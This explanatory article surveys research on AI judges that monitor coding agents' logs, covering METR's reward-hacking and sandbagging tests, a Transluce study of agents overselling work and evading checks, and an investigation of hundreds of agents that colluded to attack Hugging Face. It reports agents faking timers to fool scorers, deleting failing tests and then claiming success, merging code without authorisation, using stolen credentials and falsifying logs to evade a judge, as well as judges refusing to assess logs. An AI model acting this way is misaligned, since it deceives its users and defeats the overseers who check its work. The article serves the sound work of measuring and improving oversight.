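OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the newer study, reports that GPT-5's recall on reward hacking was 98%. GPT-5 was also METR's best judge in 2025, so a better model does not explain the rise from 87%. METR released only 7,179 of the transcripts, and the two studies may have used different cases. With at most 103 cases of reward hacking, a few runs can also change recall by several points.

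These recall figures probably overstate how much misbehaviour a judge would catch in ordinary logs. METR found the natural cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to sort transcripts. The test therefore leaves out any cheating that these methods missed, which a judge may well miss too. The sandbagging cases are unusually easy to catch because the agent writes that it wants to sabotage its task. METR warns that real sandbagging might look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case no judge could detect it from a single transcript.

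In METR's test, hiding the agents' reasoning from the judges made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, although METR had only a few such runs with visible reasoning. Hiding it clearly lowered the judges' scores on sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake in the code can look like an honest one. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter and vaguer, to mix several languages or to digress, and the judges did about as well as before. The rewriting kept most of the content, though, so this is weak evidence about agents that leave out the incriminating reasoning.

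Some of the judges' mistakes were basic. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, replaced the computer's clock function so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in its code described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

METR also found that judges rarely used the middle of the 10-point scale, which makes false alarms hard to control. If nearly every run scores 0 or 10, moving the threshold from 4 to 7 changes almost nothing, so the developer has to change the prompt or the model instead.

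Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore count refusals and treat a refused log as unread rather than sound.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested raise too many false alarms to be a feasible way to catch nearly every case. OpenTools puts these at 3,000 for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That ratio would arise if about 3% of runs were faulty and the judge had a 5% false-positive rate and near-perfect recall. Hall and Thompson do think judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is overall.

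### How often do coding agents oversell their work?

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used judges to make this kind of estimate from 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Zhang and colleagues work at Transluce, a research group that also makes software for analysing agents' logs.

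The judges looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which it weakens checks on its work without permission. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then told the user, with a tick mark, that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, so a judge could catch the fault by comparing the reasoning with the final report. In other sessions, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it.

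| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour is therefore the rate in SWE-chat, and the rate across both collections is about 1%. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

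The rate of severe misbehaviour depends on how severity is defined. A session counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, if there was evidence of malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going directly into a live product. The same misleading sentence could therefore count as severe in one session but not in another, depending on what happened next.

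To build each judge, the researchers gave Claude Fable a rough description of the behaviour, annotated transcripts that contained it, and good instructions for judging unrelated behaviours. Fable turned these into instructions with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. The worked examples came from separate sessions that the researchers had spot-checked. The researchers then reviewed the instructions and rewrote parts by hand. Each judge had to record whether the behaviour was present, whether it was severe and whether the decision was a "tough call".

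The researchers designed the refinement process particularly to avoid false positives among the severe cases. This makes it more likely that the flagged sessions are real, but it does less to find the cases that the judge missed. If a judge has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and flags a share $m$ of all sessions, the true share of faulty sessions is

$$p=\frac{m-f}{r-f}.$$

The 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions flagged for severe overselling could therefore correspond to quite different true rates.

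| Recall | False-positive rate | True rate of severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 0% | 3.0% |

The judge flagged only 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions for severe overselling, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.1%. If that rate was the same on SWE-chat, nearly all of the 1.8% of sessions flagged there are real cases, and the true rate is probably higher because of missed cases. But the two collections come from different users and projects, and the judge may misread one kind of session more often.

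The formula also qualifies Hall and Thompson's advice about using judges for estimates, because its result is sensitive to the false-positive rate. In the example with 8,600 sessions, the judge flagged 6.8%. With the correct false-positive rate of 5%, the formula gives the true fault rate of 2%. A developer who assumed a false-positive rate of 4% would get 3.1%, and one who assumed 6% would get 0.9%. Even with METR's 1,014 reviewed sound transcripts, a developer could measure a false-positive rate of 5% only to within about 1.3 percentage points, which isn't precise enough for estimating rare faults.

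A better way is to have people check a random sample of the flagged sessions. If they check 100 of the 584 and find 28 real faults, the judge has probably caught faults in 1.4% to 2.5% of all sessions. The developer still has to allow for faults the judge missed, but no longer needs to know its false-positive rate.

### Investigating an incident with AI analysts

A judge that counts faults applies the same test to every log. After a serious incident, investigators also need to know what happened, in what order and why.

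METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

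Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading at 250 words per minute would need about 50 hours for each, or more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, though the credits also covered analysing the messages.

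One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts were also bad at telling attempts to trick the automatic scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories in its results.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose logs it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change and the code's owner might have approved it too. The second analyst made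 the same error more strongly, probably because it was the same model reading the same excuses.

The investigators checked the work in different ways, depending on the claim:

- To find out whether the transcripts were complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board.
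- To check their reconstruction of when each action happened, they compared it with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- To check the analysts' accounts of what agents had done, they read selected excerpts themselves.

The sampling checks work well because each one has a clear answer. Reading excerpts worked less well because the messages were strings of abbreviations and code names that made little sense out of context, and because the analysts had chosen which excerpts to show. Even the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name, for a stage of one of the agents' projects until their third visit.

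METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But nobody could have read all this material in the time available, so an investigation by human researchers would have been much less complete.

The logs were not fully reliable either. The agents had found a shortcut to the secret strings that were meant to prove they had completed their hacking tasks. They expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify them, although OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent ran a different command from the one that appeared in the log. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they show that agents may try to alter their logs if they expect a judge to read them. A judge therefore also needs a separate record that the agent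 can't change, like the log in Proof-of-Execution Memory.

### What do developers report about their own judges?

Leading developers use judges to read the logs of agents they use internally. In the usual arrangement, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a separate model reviews transcripts and flags suspicious activity, and people then examine the flags and decide how to respond. The results depend on the human reviewers as well as the judge.

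Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models trained to commit sabotage. Its automated auditor identified only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for worrying behaviour. The automated scores therefore helped locate evidence even where the auditor's overall conclusion was wrong, which is a good reason for people to read the highest-scoring transcripts as well as the judge's summary. Still, three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and transcripts from an audit may differ from those of ordinary work.

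Anthropic's check of its monitors against three real incidents, described earlier, is closer to a field test.

OpenAI has promised to publish results from its monitorability tests with future frontier reasoning models, and has added them to its reports on several older ones, including GPT-5 and o3. It is also releasing data and code so that others can run the tests. The results measure how well a judge can monitor a particular model in these tests, but not the error rates of the monitors that OpenAI runs on its own agents.

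Neither company appears to publish regular figures on how many internal runs its monitors flag, what share of the flags are correct, or how many known faults the monitors miss. The first two would be fairly easy to report, since staff already review the flags. Measuring misses takes more work because someone has to plant faults or search the unflagged logs. Companies may also worry that detailed results would help attackers, or future models trained on them, avoid detection. That is a reason to keep the prompts and missed cases private, but it applies much less to overall rates.

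### What should a developer have to show?

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to check such things from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they do this by trying to verify or disprove specific safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the idea to judges of internal agents. Two of their six claims concern the quality of the judges:

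- Detection: if an agent began operating inside the company outside its developer's control, the monitors would detect it.
- Trust: the monitors themselves are trustworthy.

The most direct evidence for detection would come from staged incidents. If a judge catches all of $n$ independent incidents, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on incidents of that kind is below

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Staged incidents, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
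|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Anthropic's hacking classifiers caught all three real incidents, but classifiers that miss more than half of such cases could still catch three. To claim a miss rate below 5%, a developer needs the classifiers to catch about 60 staged incidents without a miss. The incidents also have to be varied, since 60 versions of one attack show little about whether the classifiers would catch a different one. Because Taylor and colleagues found that agents are becoming harder to monitor in several respects, the developer would have to repeat the tests with each new agent.

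Trusting a judge requires separate evidence that it reports the faults it recognises. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so the judge may share the agent's habits or be inclined to excuse it. METR faced this problem in the Hugging Face investigation, where its analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

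A developer could test whether a judge favours its own model by giving it the same faulty log several times, changing only the model named as the agent. A judge that is more lenient when its own model is named fails. In the *MALT* tests, telling judges which model they were reading made no difference to how well they detected sandbagging, which is mildly reassuring. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a judge. Passing is only weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because a judge can recognise its own model's style without being told, and may behave better than usual if it knows it is being tested. For important cases, a developer could add a judge from another company, though this would mean showing that company the logs.

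Outsiders may soon learn more about how accurate such claims are. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. One of their four questions is whether anyone could detect reasoning about subverting OpenAI's controls. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help readers judge how much to trust a favourable finding.
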